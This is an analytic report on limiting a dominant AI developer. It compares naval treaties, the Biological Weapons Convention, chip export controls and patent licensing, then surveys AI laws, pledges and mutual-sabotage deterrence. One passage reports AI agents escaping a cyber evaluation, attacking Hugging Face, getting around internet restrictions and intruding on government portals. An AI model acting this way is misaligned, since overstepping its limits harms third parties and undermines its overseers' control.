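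The treaty allowed the United States and the British Empire 525,000 tons of capital ships each and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3. France and Italy got 175,000 each. With a few exceptions, none of the five could start a new capital ship for ten years. Japanese admirals wanted 70 percent of American strength, but American codebreakers were reading Japan's cables and knew Japan would accept 60 percent. In return for Japan's acceptance, the United States and Britain promised not to build new bases in much of the western Pacific.

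The United States was the country best placed to win the naval race, yet it limited itself in the Washington treaties, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty mostly restrained states that had no bomb. Isoroku Yamamoto, who later planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, had seen American factories and thought the ratio set for the two countries' fleets suited Japan because it was "a treaty to restrict the other parties".

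Only a few shipyards could build a battleship, the work took years, and nobody could hide a 200-metre hull. The Washington naval treaty listed the ships each country could keep, and governments had to report the dates and dimensions of new ones. EBSCO, a reference publisher, notes that the treaty also specified how to scrap a ship, so that no navy could pass off superficial damage as scrapping. The US Navy sank its own unfinished battleship *Washington* in 1924.

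Rivals could count ships without inspectors, but weight was harder to check. In the 1930s Italy built battleships of more than 40,000 tons and reported that they were within the 35,000-ton limit.

### What the treaty prevented

Michael Krepon reports in *Naval Treaties* (Arms Control Wonk, 2012) that the United States gave up 771,000 tons of capital ships, Britain 591,000 and Japan 415,000, but these totals include many older ships. According to *The Great War at Sea* (2014), 116 capital ships were still afloat when the First World War ended, far more than anyone could justify in peacetime, so navies would have retired many of them without a treaty. The new ships that governments had already approved are a better baseline for measuring the treaty's effect.

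| Country | New capital ships approved | Finished as capital ships | Cancelled or turned into aircraft carriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16 | 3 | 13 |
| Japan | 16 | 2 | 14 |
| Britain | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 36 | 5 | 31 |

The treaty let Britain build two smaller battleships instead, so the net reduction was 29 ships. That is an upper limit on the treaty's effect, because governments also cancel ships for lack of money. Congress had turned down a larger programme in 1919, Britain was cutting its budget, and the navy was taking almost a third of Japanese government spending. If the three governments would have dropped half of the 31 ships anyway, the treaty led to a net reduction of 13 or 14 ships.

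### Cruisers, carriers and Japan's exit

The Washington treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit how many a navy could build. Navies soon began building cruisers up to those limits. Krepon calls the ten-year break in battleship building "a fiction" because the competition moved to cruisers and submarines.

The London Naval Treaty of 1930 gives a rough idea of how much building shifted from capital ships to other warships. It capped the three main navies' heavy cruisers at a combined 435,200 tons, about a quarter of the capital-ship tonnage they had given up. If they would have built half of those cruisers anyway to replace old ones, the share falls to an eighth. Including submarines and smaller warships would raise the share, but "fiction" still seems too strong.

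Tonnage is also a poor measure of what the ships could do. A heavy cruiser was no match for a battleship, but the Washington treaty let the United States and Japan each convert two unfinished capital ships into aircraft carriers, and both of Japan's, the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*, took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor. An estimate of substitution therefore needs both the share of effort that moves to a new activity (s) and the value of that activity relative to the old one (e). The limit keeps 1 − s × e of its effect. It keeps 87.5 percent if a quarter of the effort moves and is half as valuable in its new use, but nothing if half moves and is twice as valuable.

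The London treaty extended the limits to all cruisers, destroyers and submarines, three years after a conference in Geneva had failed to do so. Navies found gaps in the new limits. Japan, for example, built four large cruisers with 6-inch guns, which the treaty put in a separate category, and later refitted them with 8-inch guns. Meanwhile the United States stayed below its limits. Krepon notes that even in 1936 its building plans would not have reached full treaty strength before 1942. Henry Stimson, who led the American delegation in London, blamed Congress, the president and the public, not the treaty. If he was right, the limits had little effect on American shipbuilding in those years.

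In December 1934 Japan gave two years' notice that it was leaving the Washington treaty, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936, a little over 13 years after the treaty came into force. Japan began building the *Yamato*, the largest battleship ever made, in 1937 and finished it in December 1941, so other navies had seven years' warning of a ship that broke the old limits. The warning was this long because the signatories had scrapped their surplus ships instead of storing them, so a country that left the treaty had to build new ones.

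### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. Britain's original draft included verification, but the United States and the Soviet Union took it out. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Compliance also depends on a laboratory's purpose, since scientists may grow anthrax to make a vaccine and could use similar equipment to make a weapon.

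According to Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, the Soviet Union decided between 1969 and 1971 to build a large new biological weapons programme. Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian agency, came to employ 30,000 to 40,000 people, and the whole programme may have employed 65,000. Few employees knew its full purpose; at one virus institute, about 30 of 4,200 staff had clearance for the weapons work.

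In 1979 an outbreak of anthrax in the city of Sverdlovsk killed at least 64 people. A declassified American report, the Office of the Historian's *Intelligence Assessment*, blamed an accident at a long-suspected military site. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme became clear only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. According to the Federation of American Scientists, he revealed that it was ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had violated the Biological Weapons Convention.

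The Biological Weapons Convention ended neither superpower's biological weapons programme. President Nixon had renounced the weapons in 1969, more than two years before anyone signed the convention, so American compliance was a selection effect. The Soviet Union appeared to comply but continued its programme. A researcher writing in 1978 could therefore have wrongly credited the convention with ending both programmes.

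The lack of inspections also made it hard for the United States to prove its innocence. Zilinskas describes a 1972 visit by Soviet officials to former American weapons laboratories, which the Soviet health minister later complained had been superficial. Security officers told Soviet weapons scientists that the Americans were still developing biological weapons and that they had to do the same. Senior intelligence officials probably knew the claim was false, but few people could contradict them.

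### What a clean record is worth

Suppose we initially put the chance that a state is cheating on a treaty at 30 percent, and then nobody catches it cheating. If inspectors catch 95 percent of cheats, the chance falls to 2 percent. If they catch only 20 percent, it falls to about 26 percent. A clean record is therefore much stronger evidence of compliance for battleships than for laboratories, where cheating is harder to detect.

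The Soviet case suggests that the chance of detecting a violation can be very low, although how low depends on what counts as detection. The convention came into force in 1975. The Sverdlovsk outbreak raised serious suspicion after four years, Pasechnik gave a detailed account after 14, and Yeltsin admitted the violation after 17.

| What counts as detection | Wait | Implied chance per year | Chance within two years |
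|---|---|---|---|
| Serious suspicion | 4 years | 25% | 44% |
| A detailed account from an insider | 14 years | 7% | 14% |
| An official admission | 17 years | 6% | 11% |

One case can't support precise rates, and these may be too high because they leave out violations that nobody has discovered. Even 44 percent is below the two-thirds that the deterrence inequality required with its original values. Suspicion alone also did little. The Soviet programme continued after the Defense Intelligence Agency's *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat* publicly accused the Soviet Union of violating the convention in the 1980s.

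### Finding data centres, training runs and research

Large data centres are the part of AI development most like battleships, because they are hard to hide. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites reliably find sites that use more than 10 megawatts by spotting their cooling equipment. That is enough power for about 10,000 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip. New chips are also easy to track at the source, because one company, TSMC, makes almost all of the advanced ones.

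Existing chips are a bigger problem. The research organisation Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, but the large sites it has located hold only 15 percent of the total. If even 1 percent of the 4.5 million untraced chips were in secret sites, those 45,000 chips would fill more than four sites of the size that satellites can reliably find. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to be the first part of enforcement to fail as dangerous AI comes to need less computing power, because smaller sites look like ordinary buildings.

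A large training run, like a battleship's weight, is hard to check from outside, because other states may know that a data centre exists without knowing what its chips are doing. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, concludes that states could verify many agreements, particularly rules for data centres, without speculative new technology, although some would need major investment. For example, inspectors could measure power use and network traffic, or rerun part of a declared job to see whether the results match. These checks all require access to the site, which navies did not need to count each other's battleships.

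Research on algorithms is closest to biological weapons research because both are hard to detect. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of them with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher calls clusters of that size "effectively undetectable" and thinks AI research is harder to find than earlier secret weapons programmes. But some ideas work only at large scale, and testing those would take enough chips to attract attention.

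Scher's 28 possible verification methods include rewards for whistleblowers, interviews and short-notice inspections. The Chemical Weapons Convention already allows any member to demand such an inspection, but none ever has. Insiders may be more useful, and Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people matter to frontier research. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, suggests that people in a secret project might report it because they fear the technology themselves. That is plausible, but Biopreparat had tens of thousands of staff and stayed largely secret for about 15 years. Soviet scientists also heard that the other side was cheating, and a government could tell its AI researchers the same.

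### Substitution and duration in an AI agreement

The 1963 ban on nuclear tests shows what can happen when states limit only what they can verify. The United States wanted at least seven on-site inspections a year, and the Soviet Union offered three. War on the Rocks, an online magazine about security, points out that neither number came from technical experts and that the final treaty left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspections. Both countries then moved their testing underground.

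A limit on large training runs could have a similar result. Developers might split a run across many small sites, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists as a growing challenge for inspectors, or put more effort into algorithms. Scher points out that if states controlled only computing power, progress would continue through better algorithms and data, so the draft treaty restricts research as well as chips. A better algorithm also makes every later training run cheaper, so the value of the new activity (e) could be greater than one, as it arguably was when Japan turned battleships into carriers.

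Better algorithms would also shorten the useful life of a limit on data centres. Suppose that a dangerous training run needs 100,000 chips today, that satellites can find any site with more than 10,000, and that algorithms become three times as efficient every year. After about two years, a site too small for satellites to find reliably could carry out the same run. If restrictions on research slowed progress to a tenth of that rate, reaching that point would take about 21 years. Scher guesses that criminal penalties might cut research effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, but calls this speculative. Progress might also fall by less than effort, especially if AI systems do much of the research.

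How long a treaty stays in force can be very different from how long it restrains its members. The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force for more than 50 years, but it never stopped the Soviet programme. The naval limits lasted 13 years and, for most of that time, kept the main navies from building new battleships.

An AI agreement could also end much more abruptly than the naval treaties did. Koopmanschap and Barten treat cutting the power to a monitored data centre as a reliable last resort, but a government that retook the site could turn the chips back on within days. A requirement to give two years' notice would be of little use against a state that ignored it. To get anything like the seven years of warning that Japan's rivals had, the parties would have to dismantle the chips and control the factories that could replace them.

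## Chip export controls and compulsory patent licensing

To hold back China, the United States restricts who can buy the best AI chips and the machines that make them. These controls slow diffusion from the leader to its nearest rival, while compulsory licensing speeds diffusion by making a company let others use technology it owns. Both policies mainly affect how long a lead lasts, the second factor in the accounting scheme, whereas AI safety laws regulate how the leader develops its models. Economists have measured the effect of compulsory licensing in two historical cases with good comparison groups, but the chip controls lack such a group.

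### From the first controls to the rule of November 2026

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell China Nvidia's best AI chips, the A100 and H100, or American equipment for making advanced chips. Nvidia then designed the A800 and H800 for Chinese customers. These calculated about as fast as the originals but exchanged data with other chips more slowly. A second rule blocked them in October 2023, so Nvidia brought out the H20, which was much slower.

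Dutch and Japanese companies also make equipment that chip factories need, so China could have replaced some American machines with theirs. In 2019, under American pressure, the Dutch government let ASML's licence to ship one of its most advanced machines to China expire before the company shipped it. Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of equipment in July 2023, and in September the Netherlands extended its licence requirement to some of the next-best machines. China bought heavily in the meantime. Its share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14 percent in 2022 to 29 percent in 2023, although ASML was also catching up on old orders.

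American policy became less consistent in 2025. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) recounts how the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule that January, a worldwide licensing scheme for chips that also controlled some model weights. The Trump administration stopped sales of the H20 to China in April, announced in May that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, and allowed H20 sales again that summer. In January 2026 it began considering, case by case, applications to sell China the much faster H200.

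The current rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Until then, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), exporters needed a licence to send advanced chips to about 40 countries, or to any company headquartered in China, wherever it operated. But a Chinese company could rent the same chips over the internet from a data centre in a third country. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers the controls, says the new rule is meant to close that route (BIS, 2026).

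An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The limit equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule also covers companies from other countries under an American arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran.

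The limit can apply to chips already abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a data centre may need American permission to start renting its existing chips to Chinese customers. Data centres that were above the limit when the rule took effect have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds the United Arab Emirates to that list.

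A limit of 750 H100s still leaves room for serious research. DeepSeek reported that training V3, the base model for R1, took about 2.8 million hours of H800 time, which 750 such chips could complete in five months. However, the largest training runs have grown since V3's release in December 2024. A company could also rent just under the limit at each of several data centres, because the rule adds their chips together only if the centres are linked. Without those links, the company could not carry out one enormous training run, but it could still run hundreds of small experiments.

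The November rule also abolished the export control on model weights, which the United States had never enforced. American export law therefore restricts hardware much more tightly than trained models, and the leading companies keep their best weights secret mainly for their own reasons.

### China's access to computing power

Epoch AI surveyed the world's large AI supercomputers in March 2025 and found that the United States had about 75 percent of their computing power and China 15 percent. The survey covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world total, so the true shares could be quite different.

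Smuggling is even harder to count. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Chip analysts put legal sales of the H20 in China that year at about a million. An H20 has 15 percent of an H100's processing score, so those sales equal about 150,000 H100s. If most of the smuggled chips were H100s or similar chips, smuggling supplied about as much raw computing power as the H20 did. The score understates how well the H20 runs finished models, because the chip has fast memory.

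Estimates of Chinese chip production depend on whether they include chips made with silicon from Taiwan. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. But CSIS had reported in March that Huawei already held more than two million dies, the pieces of silicon at the heart of a chip, which it had obtained from TSMC through intermediaries. That would be enough for about a million of Huawei's best chips. Using Huawei's sales to measure what Chinese factories can produce would therefore include silicon made in Taiwan. The November rule makes it harder for chip factories to supply designers that the United States hasn't approved.

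### Measures of the lead

Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, are about four months behind the best closed ones. On cyber tasks, the UK AI Security Institute puts the gap at four to seven months. Chinese companies make many of the strongest open-weight models, so these figures give a rough idea of the gap between China and the United States, but only a rough one, because a company may publish an older model and keep a better one private. Epoch compared the two countries directly in January 2026 and found that Chinese models had been an average of seven months behind since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

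Leads between companies are shorter. The top place on Epoch's index changed hands 17 times from February 2024 to June 2026, or about once every seven weeks. In Epoch's January comparison, every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States, so most of these changes were between American companies. A country can therefore hold a steady lead while none of its companies does, and a model of the race has to specify whether it is about countries or companies.

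A lead of a given number of months also means a larger gap when progress is faster. At the pace Sytsma used, with AI software doubling in efficiency every six months, the leader's software would be about 1.6 times as efficient as that of a company four months behind. If automated research made progress four times as fast, it would be about six times as efficient. All these measures compare released models, so they would understate the lead of a company that kept its best model private.

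### Why the lag doesn't measure the controls

The chip controls and the four-month lag are both facts about 2026, but it doesn't follow that the controls caused the lag, or that they failed because it is short. Suppose that a follower's own research advances at a fraction s of the leader's speed, and that copying closes the gap at a yearly rate d. The follower falls behind because it is slower, but the further behind it is, the more it can copy. Its lag in years therefore settles at

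L = (1 − s) / d

Many combinations of s and d give the same lag. The last column of this table shows what would happen if lifting the controls raised the follower's own speed by a tenth of the leader's speed.

| Follower's own speed (s) | Diffusion rate (d) | Lag with controls | Lag without controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of the leader's | 0.3 | 4 months | None |
| 50% | 1.5 | 4 months | 3.2 months |
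| 0% (it only copies) | 3.0 | 4 months | 3.6 months |

The controls would account for the whole lag in the first case and a tenth of it in the last. A diffusion rate of 0.3 is the fastest that Sytsma allowed in his simulations, and Gan's figure of 1.28 is close to the middle row, so we can't tell from the published models which case is realistic.

Researchers could estimate diffusion more directly by measuring how long rivals take to match individual techniques. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024, and DeepSeek published R1 just over four months later. DeepSeek may already have been working on similar methods, so the gap doesn't measure copying alone. But with dozens of such cases, researchers could test whether rivals match techniques the leader published faster than ones it kept secret. If rivals matched both equally fast, they were probably relying mostly on their own research.

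Computing power gives another rough check. Epoch estimates that the computing power used in the largest training runs grows four- to fivefold a year. If nothing else mattered, a country with a fifth as much computing power would be 12 to 14 months behind. The average lag was seven months, so better methods, copying or a concentration of chips in a few Chinese companies must have made up some of the difference. Even a lag of 12 to 14 months wouldn't measure the effect of the controls, because the United States would probably have had more chips than China without them.

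The effect of the controls is also hard to measure because governments tighten them when a rival seems to be catching up. Strict controls may therefore coincide with short leads even if they work. Coalitions against strong leaders looked ineffective for much the same reason. The controls may also help Chinese chipmakers by giving them customers who would otherwise buy from Nvidia, in which case their effect on the lead could be positive in 2023 and negative in 2033.

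To estimate the effect of the controls, researchers would first need to know how many chips Chinese companies would have bought without them, which they might infer from orders before October 2022 and from purchases by similar companies elsewhere. They would then have to subtract the chips that China replaced by smuggling, renting or making its own, and work out how much the missing computing power slowed the companies down. One way is to compare work that needs many chips with work that needs few. If the controls matter, Chinese developers should have fallen further behind in training large models than in improving small ones, relative to developers in countries that could buy freely.

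The February 2027 deadline allows a better test than any so far. Some Chinese companies rent much of their computing power abroad, while others mostly own their chips. If the two groups were improving at the same rate before the deadline and the renters then fell behind, the rule would be the likely cause. Researchers would need monthly figures for each company's computing power, which companies don't publish. However, BIS expects exporters to keep records of how data centres check their customers, so the American government may get some of this data.

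### When controls protect the leader

A model of dominance has to include both how far the controls set China back and how much they help the United States, because controls that keep a rival from becoming dominant may help the leader to do so. Suppose they lower the chance of Chinese dominance from 4 to 2 percent but raise the chance of American dominance from 4 to 7 percent. The total risk then rises from 8 to 9 percent, although the policy would look successful in a study of China alone.

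In his argument about outgrowing the world, Davidson thinks a leader is more likely to cut its trade ties gradually than all at once. A country with more than half of world output might not have to cut them at all, because threatening to do so could win it trade terms that preserve its lead. But chip controls alone wouldn't be enough to preserve that lead. Forethought points out that if a company sells access to its AI, foreign developers can train their own models on the answers, and that buyers of chips or robots can take them apart.

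The November rule already affects countries that aren't America's rivals. A Brazilian company now needs a licence to buy chips that an American company could install in São Paulo without one if the exporter reports the sale. BIS may grant most of these licences. But Brazil and Malaysia are among the third countries that might one day help to check a dominant actor, and the rule gives American companies an advantage over local ones in those markets. BIS also says its mission includes "continued U.S. strategic technology leadership", which is a wider aim than keeping chips from China's army.

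### Free patents from Bell

Compulsory licensing has a longer record. In 1949 the US government sued to break up the Bell System, which ran most of the American telephone network and made its own equipment. The case ended in 1956 with a consent decree, a court-enforced settlement. Bell stayed intact, but it had to license its 7,820 existing patents free of charge and keep out of every industry except telecommunications. Those patents were 1.3 percent of all American patents in force, and more than half were useful mainly outside telecommunications.

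Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, studied the 1956 consent decree that made Bell license its existing patents royalty-free. They compared Bell's patents with similar patents owned by others, and measured follow-on invention by citations, since a new patent has to cite the earlier ones it builds on. The decree led to a lasting increase in innovation, but only outside telecommunications.

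In a 2017 working paper, Watzinger and colleagues matched 4,533 Bell patents from before the lawsuit with 70,180 others of the same year and technical field that inventors had cited equally often up to 1949. Between 1955 and 1960, other companies cited each Bell patent 0.135 times a year, 17 percent more than the rate of about 0.115 they would have reached without the decree. Citations by young, small companies and individual inventors rose by 32 percent, and those by everyone else by about 6 percent. The extra patents were worth up to $5.8 billion, according to the American Economic Association's *Antitrust and innovation* (2021), but that upper limit assumes nobody would have made the inventions without the decree.

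Two groups showed no effect. The first was General Electric, Westinghouse and two other large companies, which already had patent agreements with Bell and so gained nothing new from the decree. They didn't cite Bell's patents more often afterwards. This suggests that the licences caused the increase elsewhere, because a general boom in Bell's fields should have shown up in these companies' patents too. The second group was the telecommunications industry, the subject of the lawsuit. Bell's telephone companies bought their equipment from Bell's own factories, so a competitor with a free licence still had hardly anyone to sell to.

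The ban on entering other industries may explain part of the 17 percent. A start-up had more reason to invest once it knew Bell could never compete with it. The comparison with General Electric and Westinghouse doesn't rule this out, because companies of that size had less to fear from Bell.

The decree was also mild, and Bell had helped choose it. The Defense Department argued that the country's security depended on keeping Bell intact. The attorney general then invited the company to suggest concessions that would do it "no real injury", and Bell offered to license its patents, for which it had been charging only 1 to 6 percent of the sale price. As the settlement took shape in early 1954, shares in AT&T, Bell's parent company, rose about 11 percent relative to the market. The study therefore measures the effects of a remedy that the leader could easily accept. An AI company whose models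 the armed forces relied on could make the same national security argument.

### German patents after the First World War

The second case was much harsher on the patent owners. During the First World War the United States confiscated more than 4,500 chemical patents from German and other enemy owners. From 1919 to 1926 it licensed 727 of them to American companies at low prices. In *Compulsory Licensing*, Moser and Voena (2012) divided the chemical industry's patents into 7,248 narrow fields, 336 of which had received at least one licence. They counted how many patents American inventors obtained in each field from 1875 to 1939.

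After 1918 the licensed fields gained about 0.15 more American patents a year than the others. The average field had 0.62, so the increase was roughly a quarter, or about 50 extra patents a year across all 336 fields. French inventors, who couldn't use the licences, showed no increase in the same fields. If Americans had done better only because German competitors were absent, the French should have benefited too. American companies took licences mostly in fields where they were weak, so the study's main estimate may be too low.

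The full effect didn't appear until the patent applications of the late 1920s, six to nine years after the government granted most of the licences. American chemists first had to learn what the patents left out. The German company BASF had described its process for making ammonia in detail but said little about the catalysts, and American companies needed almost a decade to reproduce it. The Winthrop Chemical Company acquired Bayer's machines as well as its patents but still couldn't make the 63 drugs it was supposed to sell, because the United States had jailed or deported the German supervisors. Du Pont's first batches of indigo dye came out green. The licences Du Pont held later raised its patenting about four times as much as licences held by other companies did, which suggests that it learned mainly by making the products.

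German inventors recovered quickly. In the licensed fields, they obtained 103 American patents in 1911, two in 1919 and 103 again in 1930. But their share of all patents in those fields fell from 67 percent in 1911 to 37 percent in 1930 because others were inventing more. Tariffs on foreign chemicals and better scientific training probably contributed. Losing the patents doesn't seem to have discouraged German research. Baten, Bianchi and Moser found that American licensing was associated with 28 percent more invention in Germany. If licensing also speeds up the leader, studying only the followers overstates how much licensing narrows the gap.

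| | Bell decree | German chemical patents |
|---|---|---|
| Patents licensed | 7,820 | 727 |
| Comparison | Similar patents with other owners | Chemical fields without licences |
| Main effect | 17% more citations by other companies | About 25% more American patents |
| Delay | Almost none | Six to nine years for the full effect |
| No effect on | Telecommunications; companies that already had agreements | French inventors |

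### From patents to model weights

Neither percentage is a diffusion rate, and a patent count doesn't measure research speed. If 20 percent more patents did mean 20 percent faster research, a follower at half the leader's speed would rise to 60 percent of it, and with a diffusion rate of 1.5 its lag would fall from 4 to 3.2 months. But the German effect took longer to appear than the current AI boom has lasted.

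Sharing model weights would give a follower much more than licensing patents, and much sooner. Anyone can read a patent, so a licence adds only the permission to use it, and the American chemists had permission for years before they had the skill. A copy of the weights is a finished product that a company with enough chips could run the same day. But the weights don't contain the training data or the methods behind them, so the recipient would catch up once and might then fall behind again. Computing power helps a follower do its own research, and transferring existing chips also takes them away from the leader. If the United States had 75 percent of the world's AI computing power and China had 15 percent, moving ten percentage points from the United States to China would cut the ratio from 5 to 2.6.

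Weights and chips are also worth more together. A follower with the weights but no way to get chips would be much like a telephone maker with a free Bell licence but no customers. A government that required its companies to share their weights abroad while restricting chip exports would partly undo its own policy.

A law could instead make the leader license every model a fixed time after finishing it. The lead in usable models could then never exceed that time, whatever the values of s and d. A six-month delay would have no effect on a four-month lead, but it would cut a two-year lead by 18 months. The law would also give the leader a reason to hide its progress. Bell similarly began to delay publishing its new patents in early 1955, when it learned that it could still charge royalties on any patent published after the decree.

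## Laws, pledges and threats directed at leading AI developers

No law in force in December 2026 requires an AI company to license its models to rivals or limits how far ahead it may get. The laws that apply to leading developers require them to assess dangers, publish safety plans and report accidents, and most voluntary pledges contain similar commitments. These measures could still affect the race by slowing a leader or letting others see what it is doing. Some analysts think the threat of sabotage by rival states would do more to prevent dominance.

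| Measure | Who has to comply | Most that a breach can cost |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Companies offering general-purpose models in the EU | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and access to the EU market |
| California's frontier AI law | Large developers | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
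| White House accord | Six companies that signed | No legal penalty |
| US–China understandings | The two governments | No agreed penalty |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's own policies | Each company | Reputation |

### European and American law

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of such models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, fine developers and order them to withdraw a model from the European market.

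Under the EU AI Act, a company with $50 billion of revenue could be fined up to $1.5 billion. A fine that size is enough to make the company delay a European launch, but it is small compared with the value of dominance. The Act also exempts military and national security uses, and a company that used its best model only for its own research would probably escape most of the rules.

In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's code of practice, a guide to complying with the AI Act. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The three full signatories had published their own safety policies before the Act applied to them, so their signatures are weak evidence that the law changed their behaviour.

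The American state laws carry much smaller fines. California's maximum for one violation is 0.002 percent of that company's revenue. The laws are useful mainly for the information they provide. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers and send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. These requirements could reveal a powerful in-house model that European regulators would miss. But California doesn't have to publish the summaries, so other governments may learn little from them.

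### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on "super intelligence", his preferred term for AI. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that the White House is considering making it binding. That possibility gives the companies some reason to keep to it.

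CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies that signed the accord agreed on 3 December to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. They will only "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by that date. Outsiders will soon be able to check whether each company has an auditor, but it will be harder to check whether the auditor changes any decisions. The controls are meant to keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, so a company could meet all of them and still pull far ahead of everyone else.

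### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In September the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The two governments' announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical apart from the American use of "super intelligence". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

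Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent describes an agreement that no major military operation should start without human involvement. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), a Chinese state media report, is vaguer, with Xi calling for the two countries to coordinate on safety risks and keep AI under human control. Xi and President Biden had already agreed in 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

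It would be very hard to catch either side breaking this promise, because a missile launched on an AI's decision looks the same as one launched on an officer's. Neither government has agreed to slow down. Bessent said that American companies needed to keep their lead, and the United States tightened its chip controls three days before the summit. At the summit, Trump rejected any global regulation of AI, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*.

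The incident channel could be more useful. Veja also reports that OpenAI's agents intruded on an Australian government portal and several American government sites. If such an agent got into a Chinese military network, China might mistake the accident for an American attack. A channel that both sides trusted would lower the false-alarm rate (f) in the deterrence inequality. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, their governments had not yet settled how the channel would work.

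### Companies that stop themselves

Anthropic used to promise that it would pause development if its safeguards fell short. In February 2026 it rewrote its policy so that it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. This fits Armstrong and colleagues' finding that a leader cuts more corners when it has a close rival. The remaining pledge applies when Anthropic is well ahead, which is also when it would be most likely to become dominant. But Anthropic decides for itself how large a lead is significant.

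OpenAI has paused some of its own work. In July 2026, its agents broke out of a cyber evaluation and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI later paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. After an agent got around internet restrictions on 20 September, the company announced a much wider pause covering its most capable models. The Wall Street Journal reported that it had also shelved the October release of its new GPT-6.1 Astra model.

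This measure was followed by a clearer change in conduct than any other here, but no law required the pauses and no state had threatened OpenAI. The company's fear of losing control of its own systems (c in the race models) explains the pauses better than regulation or threats do, although pressure from American lawmakers may have contributed.

A two-week pause shortens a country's four-month lead by about an eighth. It can shorten a company's lead by a much larger share, since the company in first place on Epoch's index has changed about every seven weeks. A company that pauses alone may therefore lose first place to an American competitor while the United States stays ahead of China.

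### The argument for mutual sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the threat of sabotage by rival states already restrains the leading AI developers more strongly than pledges do. A state that builds superintelligence could use it to dominate its rivals, or could lose control of an AI that could kill everyone. Rivals therefore have reason to sabotage the project, and a state that expects sabotage has little reason to try. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which neither Cold War superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return.

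The possible attacks escalate in stages. A state would start by spying, then secretly spoil training runs or make chips fail more often. It would then move to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, then missile strikes, and finally wider hostilities.

Most of these attacks deter by making a race futile, which requires a rival to notice the project, decide to act and do enough damage. Suppose racing is worth 20 to a state if nobody interferes, as in the deterrence inequality, and the extra computing power costs 10. Racing stops being worthwhile only if sabotage is more than 50 percent likely to succeed. If each step has an 80 percent chance once the previous one has happened, sabotage succeeds 51 percent of the time, which is barely enough to deter. At 70 percent per step, it succeeds only 34 percent of the time, and the state races.

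### Seeing and stopping a project

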